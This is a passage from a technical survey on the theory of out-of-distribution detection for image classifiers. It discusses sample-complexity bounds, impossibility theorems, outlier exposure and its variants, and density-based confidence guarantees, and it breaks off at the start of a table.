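For image classifiers, the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, which for nearest-neighbour detectors is often a network's feature space. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in theory when there is a minimum gap and the input space is closed and bounded. But features can remove a gap that is obvious to a person, as when the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats.

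### How many samples the gap requires

With a known gap, detection is non-uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is also uniformly learnable if the ID data fit inside a region of known size.

Their proof divides that region into small cells, each narrow enough that one sample makes the whole cell safe to accept. With d dimensions and an ID region of diameter at most R, the number of cells M is at most

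(2 × √d × R/τ)^d

Drawing (M/0.05) × log(M/0.05) samples is enough to keep the risk at or below 5% with 95% confidence. With R = 2 and τ = 0.5, a line has eight cells, so about 810 samples are enough. The same formula gives about 20,000 samples in two dimensions and more than 10^16 in ten. It gives far more for CIFAR images, which have 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

These numbers are enough for the guarantee but not always necessary. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and a network's features may reduce it further. Still, a gap alone doesn't explain why a detector could succeed with 50,000 training images.

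If the ID region can be any size, no fixed number of samples is enough, even with a gap. This follows from Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem, named after a well-known result in supervised learning. Suppose a learner always draws 100 samples, and there are 300 points spaced far apart. A random 200 of them are ID and the other 100 are outliers, and the points within each group are equally likely. The learner sees at most 100 of the ID points, and nothing in its data distinguishes the remaining ID points from the outliers.

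If it accepts all the points it hasn't received, it accepts every outlier, for a risk of α. If it flags them all, it flags at least half the ID data, for a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. No mixture of the two does better on average, so every learner with a fixed sample size has an expected risk of at least

min(α, (1 − α)/2)

on some pair, up to an arbitrarily small amount. When outliers make up a third of inputs or fewer, this equals α, the risk of accepting everything.

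The theorem applies to any domain space in which arbitrarily large sets of points can be divided into ID data and outliers in every possible way, provided the space also contains every probability distribution on the same supports. A non-uniform learner can avoid the problem by sampling until new ID points become rare. That might take several hundred samples for 200 points and several million for two million points, so no single sample size is enough for every case.

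### Smooth densities and convex regions

A minimum gap is plausible for digits and an animal classifier, but much less so for a new bird species. Garov and Chaudhuri also give conditions that allow outliers to come arbitrarily close to ID data. One is that the density of either the outliers or the ID data changes smoothly, at a rate limited by known constants:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ

Suppose the outliers have a smooth density f on a line, with constants C = 2 and γ = 1. The ID and outlier supports are disjoint, so f is zero at every ID sample. At a distance r from a sample, f is at most 2r, so at most 2% of the outliers lie within 0.1 of that sample, and at most 0.02% lie within 0.01. A learner can therefore accept a small interval around each sample with little risk of accepting outliers, as long as the intervals shrink faster than their number grows.

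If the ID density is the smooth one, the learner instead estimates it and accepts the regions where it is high. Outliers can't be there, because the ID density has to fall to zero before it reaches them.

This partly answers the near-OOD question. Close outliers can in principle be detected if few of them, or few ID inputs, lie right next to the border. It is hard to say whether real classes meet this condition, and the earlier map of bird features suggests that they may not in that feature space.

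A further assumption is that the ID region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner can then safely accept anything between its samples. This works in one dimension but fails in two or more. If nearly all the ID data lie on the edge of a circle, the shape enclosed by any finite set of samples touches that edge only at the samples, so the detector flags almost all new ID inputs as outliers.

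| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| A known minimum gap | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known size for the ID region |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known size for the ID region |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
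| The same, with ID data that have a density | Yes | No, even with a limit on the region's size |

The negative entries mean that the assumption isn't sufficient by itself. A smaller domain space that satisfies it may still be learnable.

### Learning from positive examples alone

Positive-only learning, a much older branch of theory dating back to the 1980s, studies nearly the same problem. The learner receives examples only from inside an unknown region but has to classify points both inside and outside it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that OOD detection with a single known class can be viewed this way.

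The learner has a set of candidate regions, one of which is correct. It can accept any point that lies in every candidate consistent with its samples, since that point must be in the correct region. If the candidates are intervals and the samples are again 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, every consistent interval contains the range from 0.2 to 1.5. The learner therefore accepts that range and flags 1.8. The detector with a gap of 0.5 accepted 1.8 only because it made different assumptions.

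If the learner can return any region, this strategy succeeds exactly when the set of all finite intersections of candidates has a finite VC dimension. Intervals are learnable because their intersections are intervals or empty. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, are not learnable this way because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle. Half-planes are among the easiest regions to learn from labeled examples on both sides of the line, so the lack of negative examples makes a large difference.

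Ben-David and colleagues settled the harder case in which the learner must return one of the candidates and may use randomness. A finite VC dimension is necessary but not sufficient. For any set of samples, there must also be a short list of candidates consistent with them, and any point that the samples don't force the learner to accept must belong to only a small fraction of that list. A learner that picks from the list at random will then seldom accept a given outlier. Some sets of candidates are learnable only with this randomness.

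A November follow-up, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), considers learners that can't use randomness. As its title indicates, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't settle the problem. The result matters in logic but has little bearing on practical detectors.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies a learner that receives positive examples and can also query whether a point of its choice is positive. More classes are learnable this way than from positive examples alone, but fewer than from labeled positive and negative examples. For a detector, the equivalent would be asking a person about selected unfamiliar pictures.

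### Why real data may be kinder

All these impossibility results are worst-case results. They show that for any learner, there is some pair in the domain space on which it fails, and that pair may be highly artificial. The proof for disjoint supports places every outlier at one point in a tiny hole in the ID data. Test sets are not collected this way, and on ordinary ones even plain MSP does much better than guessing.

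Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real distributions and benchmarks have helpful properties, or because practical tests are closer to an average case than to a worst case. They acknowledge that their positive results don't explain why detectors succeed across varied applications. They propose analysing average risk, or letting the detector use a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs. For example, a batch could reveal the share of outliers, which a single input can't.

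However, an average-case guarantee would need a defensible account of which outliers are likely, and we lack one for unseen outliers. Attackers also look for worst cases deliberately, so good average performance would offer little reassurance where someone has a reason to fool the detector.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, offer a compromise between the worst case and strong assumptions about the data. Their learner receives positive examples and also unlabeled samples from a reference distribution. In the simplest version, the reference must satisfy

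(share of test data in S) ≤ (1/σ) × (share of reference data in S)

for every set of inputs S, where σ is a known number between 0 and 1. The test data here include both the ID inputs and the outliers. If half of the reference samples come from the test distribution and the other half are irrelevant, σ is 0.5. Under this condition, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes.

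The number of samples the guarantee requires grows with 1/σ². Suppose handwritten digits make up 10% of the test data but only 0.1% of the reference data. Then σ can be at most 0.01, and the guarantee requires 2,500 times as many samples as with σ = 0.5. The extra samples don't need labels, and many of them can be irrelevant. But if the test data contains a kind of outlier that the reference distribution never produces, such as digits, the condition fails for any σ and Lee and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

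## What auxiliary outliers add to the theoretical guarantees

The impossibility theorems concern learners that never see an outlier. OE trains on outliers, but this avoids the theorems' limits only if the auxiliary outliers carry information about the unseen ones. The training data can't establish that they do, so every guarantee for OE needs an assumption that links the two kinds.

### Two worlds with the same training data

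Two settings can have the same ID data and the same auxiliary outliers but differ in the outliers that appear after deployment. A learner is trained on the same kind of data in both, so the data give no basis for the learner to return different detectors. If no single detector works well in both settings, the learner fails in at least one, however many auxiliary outliers it is trained on.

In the earlier example with two ID pictures, a and b, every outlier is a in one world and b in the other. If we add a million auxiliary outliers to the training data, all copies of a third picture, c, the learner can learn to flag c. But it still has no information about whether to flag a or b, so its AUROC still averages 50% over the two worlds.

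That example depends on overlap between outliers and ID data. Without overlap, a detector that flagged everything except ID inputs would work in every world. Garov and Chaudhuri extended the argument to this case by placing the outliers in a gap in the ID data that is too narrow to detect from the samples. Auxiliary outliers from elsewhere don't reveal the gap either, so Garov and Chaudhuri's lower bound of α(1 − α) on the risk still holds, where α is the share of inputs that are outliers.

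If the auxiliary outliers always come from the same fixed collection, whatever outliers turn up later, they cannot make an unlearnable detection problem learnable. A learner without auxiliary data could have that collection built in, draw samples from it, and do exactly as well. A good collection can still help a great deal in practice, because the person who chose it guessed correctly which outliers were likely.

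The impossibility theorems are published, but their extension to OE is a short inference from them. Published work on OE does acknowledge that auxiliary outliers may be unrelated to the real ones. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the two can differ arbitrarily, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) warn in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* against assuming that they are related.

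### What an ideal OE classifier would predict

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues also worked out which predictions minimize the expected OE loss. In slightly simplified notation, the ideal probability of class y for an input x is

p(y | x) = q(x) × p_ID(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) × 1/K

Here q(x) is the probability that a training input at x is ID data rather than an auxiliary outlier, and p_ID(y | x) is the probability of class y among ID inputs at x. Suppose a ten-class classifier receives a picture with q(x) = 0.75, and 90% of ID pictures like it show dogs. The ideal probability for "dog" is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

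The value of q(x) depends on how common ID data and auxiliary outliers are at x. If neither ever occurs there, q(x) is zero divided by zero, and every prediction at x gives the same expected loss. This happens for inputs unlike anything in training. The ideal solution doesn't constrain the network's predictions for these inputs, so those predictions depend on the architecture and the training procedure.

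Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues therefore suggest choosing auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. Uniform noise meets that requirement because it can in principle produce any image, although in practice a noise image would almost never resemble a real object. But they also prove that an ideal detector trained against uniform noise ranks inputs purely by the density of the in-distribution data, and they doubt that learning to tell photographs from noise provides much information about other photographs.

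The formula also helps to explain what happens when OE doesn't transfer. The ideal MSP is

q(x) × (highest p_ID(y | x) − 1/K) + 1/K

so it combines the outlier signal with the classifier's ordinary uncertainty. If a network treats a new bird as ID data, with q close to 1, the score is roughly what it would have been without OE. This may be why OE and plain MSP did about equally well on new bird species.

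### A bound based on distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues make the missing link explicit by measuring how far the unseen outliers are from the auxiliary ones. Their bound for ordinary OE has the form

risk on ID data and unseen outliers ≤ lowest risk on ID data and auxiliary outliers + λ × L × W + sampling error

The risk on the left is the trained network's expected classification loss on ID data plus its expected OE loss on unseen outliers, weighted by the usual λ. The first term on the right is the same sum for the best available network, with auxiliary outliers in place of unseen ones. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n ID examples and 1/√m for m auxiliary outliers.

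W is the Wasserstein distance between the two outlier distributions. If each distribution were a pile of sand, W would be the average distance the sand travels when one pile is turned into the other with the least total movement. L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the OE loss can change per unit of distance between two inputs. The bound follows because moving an outlier by some distance can raise its loss by at most L times that distance.

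More auxiliary outliers reduce the sampling error but leave W unchanged. A million more street scenes don't bring street scenes any closer to birds.

The proof assumes that the losses are bounded, which is reasonable if the inputs and the network's weights are bounded. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss, which ordinary training may not do. The larger practical problem is L, which can be enormous for a neural network. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) slightly altered the pixels of test outliers, choosing the changes that best fooled each detector. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OE, the share of outliers let through rose from 3.66% to 99.94%. If such small changes to an image can change the score so much, multiplying L by any realistic W will probably give a useless bound. W also can't be calculated in advance for outliers that haven't been collected.

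### Why distance alone does not predict success

Suppose the ID data lie evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, the auxiliary outliers lie evenly between 2 and 3, and the trained detector flags everything above 1.5. It makes no mistakes on the training data. Here is how it does on three kinds of unseen outlier, each also spread evenly over its interval:

| Unseen outliers | Wasserstein distance from the auxiliary outliers | Result |
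|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 5 | 2 | All caught |
| From 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.25 | All missed |
| From −3 to −2 | 5 | All missed |

The detector misses the closest group and catches one that is farther away. The outliers between 4 and 5 are on the same side of the ID data as the auxiliary outliers but farther out, so the same cutoff catches them. Those between 1.1 and 1.4 fall between the ID data and the auxiliary outliers, and the detector could have put its cutoff anywhere in that gap. The third group is on the other side of the ID data, where the detector has no cutoff.

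None of this contradicts the bound, which is only an upper limit on the loss. To apply it here, we have to make the sudden cutoff gradual, because a sudden jump has no finite L. Let the outlier loss be 1 up to x = 1, fall linearly to 0 at x = 2, and stay there. L is then 1, the smallest possible value for a detector with a loss of 1 on all the ID data and 0 on all the auxiliary outliers. Ignoring sampling error, the bound on the unseen outlier loss is W. W is above 1 in all three rows, and the loss can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information about any of them.

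More generally, the outlier loss has to fall from its maximum to its minimum between the ID data and the auxiliary outliers, so a narrow gap forces L to be large. For a detector that separates the two perfectly, the bound can be informative only when W is smaller than the gap. Outliers between 2.5 and 3.5 would meet this condition, since W is 0.5 and the gap is 1. The bound therefore provides a guarantee only for outliers that closely resemble the auxiliary ones.

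### Training on the worst nearby outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues designed DAL, the variant of OE that makes auxiliary outliers harder, to reduce the distance term. DAL trains on the most damaging distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the auxiliary outliers. In the bound for DAL, the distance term becomes

λ × L × max(W − ρ, 0)

so it disappears once ρ is at least W. But the first term of the bound grows with ρ, because the network now has to do well on every distribution within that distance.

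On the line, this trade-off quickly becomes severe. Reaching the outliers between 4 and 5 requires ρ = 2, but moving the auxiliary outliers a distance of 2 the other way would put them exactly where the ID data is, so the network would have to be both confident and uncertain about the same inputs. Even with ρ = 0.2, a tenth of the auxiliary outliers could move onto the ID data. The network has to widen its protection in every direction because the learner doesn't know which one matters.

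Wang, Fang and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off with CIFAR-100. Training could fail when they combined a very large ρ with strong changes to the outliers, and a smaller ρ fixed the problem. Their algorithm moves outliers in the network's feature space, which changes during training, so the theorem motivates the practical method more than it guarantees its results.

In their own tests, DAL reduced the average share of outliers let through from 4.67% to 2.68% for CIFAR-10 and from 43.14% to 29.68% for CIFAR-100. The comparison by Wan and colleagues on OpenOOD v1.5, with different auxiliary data, was less favourable. These are the AUROCs:

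| Known classes | Near: OE | Near: DAL | Far: OE | Far: DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 84.5% | 85.2% | 88.2% | 88.6% |

DAL scored lower than ordinary OE in three of the six comparisons, and much lower on far outliers for CIFAR-10. Reducing one term of an upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The other terms may grow, and the actual error may already have been well below the bound.

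### A bound based on diversity

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, prove a bound that doesn't use distance. They treat detection as a yes-or-no decision and bound the detector's error rate on a mixture of ID data and unseen outliers by the sum of six terms:

- The training error is the detector's error rate on the ID data and auxiliary outliers it trained on.
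- The reducible error measures how far the detector differs from one that is ideal for the training distribution, counting only places where the training and test distributions differ. It should approach zero as training succeeds.
- The distribution shift error takes all the detectors that are ideal for the training distribution, picks the worst of them, and measures how often it disagrees with an ideal detector for the test distribution.
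- The complexity term measures how easily the class of detectors can fit random labels.
- The sampling term is √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) for M training examples, where δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- The last term, β, is four times the lowest error that any detector in the class could achieve at test time.

Training can't remove the distribution shift error, because the error depends on which detectors fit the auxiliary distribution perfectly, regardless of which one training finds. In the interval example, one such detector flags only the numbers from 2 to 3, so it would miss all three groups of unseen outliers. If half of the test inputs are outliers, the distribution shift error is 50% in every row of the table, including the row where the actual detector made no mistakes.

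A more diverse auxiliary collection rules out some of these bad detectors. If it also includes outliers between −3 and −2, every ideal detector has to flag them, so the distribution shift error for that group falls to zero, while the error for the other two groups stays the same. Yao and colleagues prove that, in general, adding new classes of outlier either lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged.

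The error itself can rise even when the bound falls. Suppose half the test outliers lie between −3 and −2 and half between 6 and 7. One detector trains on outliers from 2 to 3 and happens to accept only values from −0.5 to 1.5, so it catches all the test outliers. A second detector trains on outliers from 2 to 3 and from 6 to 7, and learns to accept everything below 1.5. Its bound is lower because its training data covers half of the test outliers, but it misses the half between −3 and −2.

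Two of the proof's assumptions are also questionable. The first is that the auxiliary outliers contain no ID inputs, which is hard to ensure with a large web collection. The second is that the class of detectors is flexible enough to include one that is ideal for both training and test data. Yao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that ReLU networks of limited width can approximate essentially any function, but that theorem requires unlimited depth. A class that flexible can fit almost any labels on a finite sample, so the complexity term need not shrink as the data grow. Taken literally, the bound could stay too high to be useful.

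Their experiments are better evidence that diversity matters than the theorem is. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, they first reduced the number of auxiliary images while keeping all 1,000 auxiliary classes, and detection stayed fairly stable. They then fixed the number of images at 10% of the full set and reduced the number of classes, and every method they tested got significantly worse. These experiments separate the effect of diversity from that of size more clearly than the 2018 experiment did.

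They also tried to create diversity by blending pairs of auxiliary outliers, giving more weight to the one that the network was less sure was an outlier. On CIFAR-100, the share of outliers mistaken for ID data was 16.30% with no blending, 12.56% with ordinary blending and 8.51% with their method, diverseMix. The theorem covers blends only if they are outliers too. On the line, an equal blend of outliers at −2 and 3 falls at 0.5, in the middle of the ID data. This is probably a smaller problem for images, because blended photographs rarely look like a real photograph of a known class.

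For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, diverseMix had a higher AUROC than OE on far-OOD data (91.35% against 90.51%) but a slightly lower one on near-OOD data (86.36% against 86.86%). It appears to have used the energy loss instead of the OE loss, and it did better than energy fine-tuning alone on both groups. So the blending probably helped, though not enough on near-OOD data to make up for using the energy loss.

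### When outliers around the boundary save ID data

Chen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for a simple model of the data. The ID data follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with the same spread σ in every direction. When d is large, nearly all of these data lie about σ√d from the centre. Nearly all test outliers lie outside a somewhat larger ball, whose radius exceeds σ√d by γσ plus an allowance for small deliberate changes to the input. The detector also uses a ball, and flags whatever lies outside it.

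The learner has to find the centre of the ID data. The average of n samples typically misses the centre by about σ√(d/n), and the detector can tolerate an error of at most about γσ, so the learner needs roughly d/γ² ID samples. Auxiliary outliers can reduce this number if they surround the ID data closely. The learner first makes a rough guess at the centre from fewer ID samples, then shifts the ball until as few auxiliary outliers as possible fall inside it or too close to it. Roughly d/γ⁴ ID samples are then enough.

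With 6,561 dimensions and γ = 3, auxiliary outliers reduce the number of ID samples required from 729 to 81, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the general theorem requires a number of auxiliary outliers that grows exponentially with γ⁴, and γ⁴ is 81 in this example. If the outliers are spread perfectly evenly around the ID data, far fewer are enough.

Most real auxiliary outliers aren't close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues also consider a collection of mostly outliers far from the ID data, with equally small shares of outliers close to the boundary and stray ID data. The far outliers are outside both good and bad balls, so they don't help the learner choose between them, and the stray ID data can favour a bad ball. Chen and colleagues solve this with outlier mining, which keeps only the auxiliary outliers within a certain range of distances from the rough centre.

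Their experiments with real images partly support this. Their training method, ATOM, ranks auxiliary images by how strongly the current network scores them as outliers, and can skip a chosen share of the hardest ones, which score lowest. With Tiny Images as the auxiliary data, a house-number classifier did best with no skipping, missing 0.07% of outliers, compared with 2.91% after skipping the hardest three-quarters. A CIFAR-100 classifier missed 44.38% with no skipping, 26.91% after skipping the hardest eighth, and 38.56% after skipping the hardest three-quarters. Tiny Images contains many pictures similar to those in CIFAR-100, so the hardest "outliers" there probably included known objects.

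In the Gaussian model, the test outliers don't have to resemble the auxiliary ones, because a ball that excludes a ring of outliers around the ID data also excludes everything beyond the ring. The auxiliary outliers help detect unseen ones because the detector is a ball and the auxiliary outliers are assumed to lie on every side of the ID data. Loosely speaking, the labelled shirts that made a clothing detector worse at finding boots covered only one side.

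This result also doesn't overturn the impossibility theorems, because detection was already possible in this model without auxiliary outliers, given enough ID data. Chen and colleagues show only that outliers can replace some of those data. Real classes also don't form a single ball. A new bird species that falls between two known ones would be inside any ball that contains both.

### Outliers collected where the detector will work

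Training outliers can also provide the link if they come from the inputs that the detector actually receives. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes SAL, a method that picks out likely outliers from unlabelled "wild" data and trains a detector on them alongside labelled ID data. With enough wild and ID data, the detector's risk comes close to the lowest possible, provided that the best achievable risk on the ID data is small and some further conditions hold.

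The guarantee applies to outliers from the same distribution as those in the wild data. This assumption is much more natural than a small Wasserstein distance from a collection of web images, but it changes the problem because the outliers are no longer strictly unseen. The guarantee does not cover a kind of outlier that first appears after the data is collected.

### Confidence far from all the data

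The theorem by Hein and colleagues, described earlier, shows that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input moves endlessly away from the training data. This holds if no two classes have logits that change identically with the input within any of the network's linear regions.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so OE doesn't remove the problem. Suppose OE has trained a two-class network with a single input x to give nearly equal logits for auxiliary outliers between 2 and 3. Beyond 3, the gap between the logits grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance. At x = 4 the top probability is only about 52%, but at x = 53 the gap is 5 and the top probability is 99.3%. To keep the top probability near 50% at every distance, the gap would need a slope of exactly zero, which the theorem's condition rules out. OE encourages a small slope near the auxiliary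 outliers, but no training example constrains the network beyond the farthest one, so adding more distant outliers would only move the problem farther out.

For images, OE could in principle make a network uncertain about every unfamiliar input within the valid pixel range without contradicting the theorem. The theorem matters more for inputs without a natural limit, such as some sensor readings.

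### A guarantee from density models

In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (2020), Meinke and Hein solve the problem of distant inputs by changing the model. They fit one mixture of Gaussians (a sum of bell-shaped curves) to the density of the ID data and another to that of the auxiliary outliers. They then combine the classifier's probabilities with the uniform distribution, and the two densities determine how much weight each gets.

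The result has the same form as the ideal OE prediction above, except that q(x) now comes from an explicit formula that applies everywhere. Let r be the ID density at x divided by the outlier density, each multiplied by the overall share of that kind of data. Then q(x) = r/(1 + r), and since no class probability from the classifier can exceed 1,

top probability ≤ (r + 1/K) / (r + 1)

As r approaches zero, this limit approaches 1/K, no matter how confident the underlying ReLU network is. The outlier density has to fall more slowly than the ID density to guarantee that r approaches zero far away.

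Suppose both densities are single Gaussians centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the ID data and 2 for the outliers. Suppose also that ID data and outliers are equally common, and that there are ten classes.

| Distance from the centre | r | Highest possible top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 10.4% |

At a distance of 4, the combined model is almost completely uncertain even if the classifier inside it assigns one class a probability of 100%. The same calculation can cover a whole neighbourhood, because the two densities can be bounded over every point within a given distance. The guarantee requires only that the ID density be low compared with the outlier density, so unseen outliers don't have to resemble the auxiliary ones.

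Near the ID data, the limit is too high to help. A new class at a distance of 1 could still receive a top probability of 62%. Pixel-based densities are also a crude measure of what a picture shows, and an unfamiliar photograph can easily have a high ID density. Chen and colleagues note that Meinke and Hein demonstrated the guarantee for neighbourhoods of uniform noise. On ordinary photographs in their CIFAR-10 tests, the method let through 3.39% of outliers, close to OE's 3.66%. When they altered the photographs to fool the detector, it let through 99.91%, about the same as OE.

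Also, the guarantee is of low confidence, which isn't always the right response. If a camera fault made every picture of a dog look far from the training data, the model would be uncertain about the dogs too.

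## What a learned signal of unfamiliarity can be trusted to do

Even a guarantee of low confidence leaves open what the low confidence means. After OE, a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) could support any of three claims about an input:

- It resembles the auxiliary outliers.
- It fits two or more known classes about equally well.
- It is new, meaning that it belongs to none of the known classes.

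Users usually want to know about the third, but all three cases can produce the same score. Suppose the ideal OE classifier in the earlier formula has ten classes. One picture is equally likely to be ID data or an auxiliary outlier, and would certainly show a dog if it were ID data. Its ideal MSP is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.1, or 0.55. Another picture is certainly ID data, and pictures like it show a dog 55% of the time and a cat 45% of the time. Its ideal MSP is also 0.55. For a picture unlike anything in training, the formula doesn't determine the MSP, which could be 0.55, 0.1 or 0.99.

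A detector that used all the probabilities could distinguish the first two pictures, because the remaining 45% is spread evenly over nine classes for the first and is all on cats for the second. But no score computed from the output can show whether an input that resembles the auxiliary outliers is really new, or whether a confident prediction on a strange input is correct.

### The "wrong question" argument

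Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure something other than novelty, and that a better score can't fix this. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Such a detector can use only the classifier's internal features and the class scores computed from them.
2. Learning to separate the known classes from one another gives a network no reason to learn what separates them all from everything else.
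3. Uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to is different from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them.
4. Such a detector will therefore make errors that no choice of score can remove.

To test the second premise, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of networks trained on ImageNet-1K, to separate ID images from one particular set of outliers. They gave it labelled examples of both, which a detector would never have in practice. The classifier still made mistakes on new images from the same two sources. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, because a nonlinear detector might separate the images better using the same features.

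The third premise has good support too. A small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about as much confidence as it did real trucks. For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, several scores did little better than chance at detecting pictures of striped patterns. Across 14 such networks and three sets of outliers, the MSP detector accepted 66.5% of outliers on average when it accepted 95% of ID images.

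One of the examples is less convincing. A text classifier had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a second collection, based on image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but the second collection uses the same three labels, so a user might well want the classifier to accept those pairs.

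More ID data wouldn't solve the problem either. Some detectors use uncertainty about a network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and would disappear with unlimited ID data, but new classes would be just as common as before.

### Does outlier exposure escape the argument?

Li and colleagues think outlier exposure doesn't generalize to kinds of novelty absent from its auxiliary data. After outlier exposure, the network still has outputs only for known classes, and the features that separate one set of outliers from in-distribution data often fail to separate another set. They also object that it lowers accuracy on known classes when conditions change.

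Although the network has no output for "none of these", a uniform prediction can serve that purpose. It is an imperfect substitute because an ambiguous ID image can also produce a nearly uniform prediction. The second premise is about training on known classes alone, whereas OE directly encourages the network to learn features that distinguish those classes from the auxiliary outliers. Some of these features are useful beyond the auxiliary data. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, OE improved detection on most of the new-class test sets.

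A measurement can also be useful without being the quantity someone ultimately cares about. Doctors take body temperature even though it is not a measure of infection. The argument shows that confidence and novelty can diverge, but not how often they will in a given application.

The objection about features is harder to answer, because OE can't make one collection of outliers represent all the others. However, the same difficulty affects the alternative that Li and colleagues recommend, which is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on

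(density of outliers at x) / (density of ID data at x)

and the top half of the fraction requires knowledge of the outliers.

They give an example with numbers on a line. The ID data follow a bell curve centred at 0, and the outliers follow an equally wide one centred at 2. A perfect model of the ID data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an input at −2 is almost certainly ID. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, ranks larger numbers as more unusual and gives the best possible AUROC. If the outliers were centred at −2 instead, the same ranking would give the worst possible AUROC.

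The probability that an input is new is therefore undefined until someone specifies which outliers are likely and how common they are. OE uses its auxiliary data as that specification. Li and colleagues consider an extra class for outliers the most natural repair, but it depends on a similar choice of examples. They doubt that any choice would suit autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar situation may be different. Much of the disagreement is then about how closely the outliers in a particular application resemble those available for training, which is an empirical question.

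### When lowering confidence provably helps

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, study a setting where the auxiliary data match, by design, the novelty the detector will meet. They use the same loss as outlier exposure, with the same weight of 0.5, but their auxiliary data are unlabelled inputs from where the detector will be used, such as scans from a new hospital. These inputs include both known and new classes, and nobody has to sort them.

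Lowering confidence on known classes sounds harmful, but the labelled training examples counteract it. For an input that appears in both the labelled and the unlabelled data, the best prediction for each class is

(p + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

where p is the true probability of that class. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, a picture that certainly shows a dog should get a top probability of 0.70. A picture of a new class appears only in the unlabelled data, so nothing counteracts the push toward uniform predictions, and its top probability should be 0.10.

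Choi and colleagues prove that if the loss is close enough to its minimum, every known example in the unlabelled data gets a higher MSP than every new one. The proof assumes that known and new inputs don't overlap, and that the labelled data include all the known examples in the unlabelled set. It also requires the average loss to be very close to the minimum, within about 0.00004 for ten classes and 5,000 examples.

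The result extends to other inputs near these examples if the network's predictions change slowly enough. If no class probability can change by more than 1 per unit of distance, the guarantee in the example reaches at most 0.3 units from each picture. The theorem establishes resemblance to the auxiliary data, so it applies to new inputs only to the extent that they resemble those already in that data, a limit that Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

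In the experiments, the unlabelled images came from the same sources as the test images, while outlier exposure used Tiny Images. The table gives averages over four sets of outliers. The error rate is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

| Known classes | Method | ID images wrongly flagged | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 6.6% | 94.7% |
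| CIFAR-10 | Data-driven confidence minimization | 1.0% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 59.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data-driven confidence minimization | 2.6% | 71.2% |

These gains are not evidence of transfer, because the method was trained on the same kinds of outlier that appear in the test. They do suggest how much better the same loss can work with matching auxiliary data, especially for CIFAR-100, though accuracy drops somewhat.

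Training on unlabelled images of the new classes did not always help a network detect them when they were close to the known ones. With five CIFAR-10 classes known and the other five new, the AUROC rose from 75.7% with plain MSP to 81.2%. With CIFAR-100 split in half in the same way, the AUROC fell slightly, from 75.4% to 74.3%, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%.

A second version of the method is meant to abstain on known classes when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Its auxiliary data are validation images that the classifier has misclassified. One test used tissue images from five hospitals. Training included images from only three of them, so Choi and colleagues tested transfer on the other two, measuring accuracy on the 90% of images with the highest confidence. The method reached 82.5%, compared with 70.4% for plain MSP and 75.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the validation data.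 It made almost no difference on satellite images from later years than the training data, where the corresponding figures were 56.2%, 55.2% and 56.0%.

### Why silence is weaker evidence than an alarm

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. It catches 95% of the novel inputs that resemble its auxiliary outliers and 40% of those that don't. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900 inputs. These rates are hypothetical. The table compares two mixes of the two kinds of novel input.

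| | 80 like the auxiliary outliers, 20 unlike | 20 like, 80 unlike |
|---|---|---|
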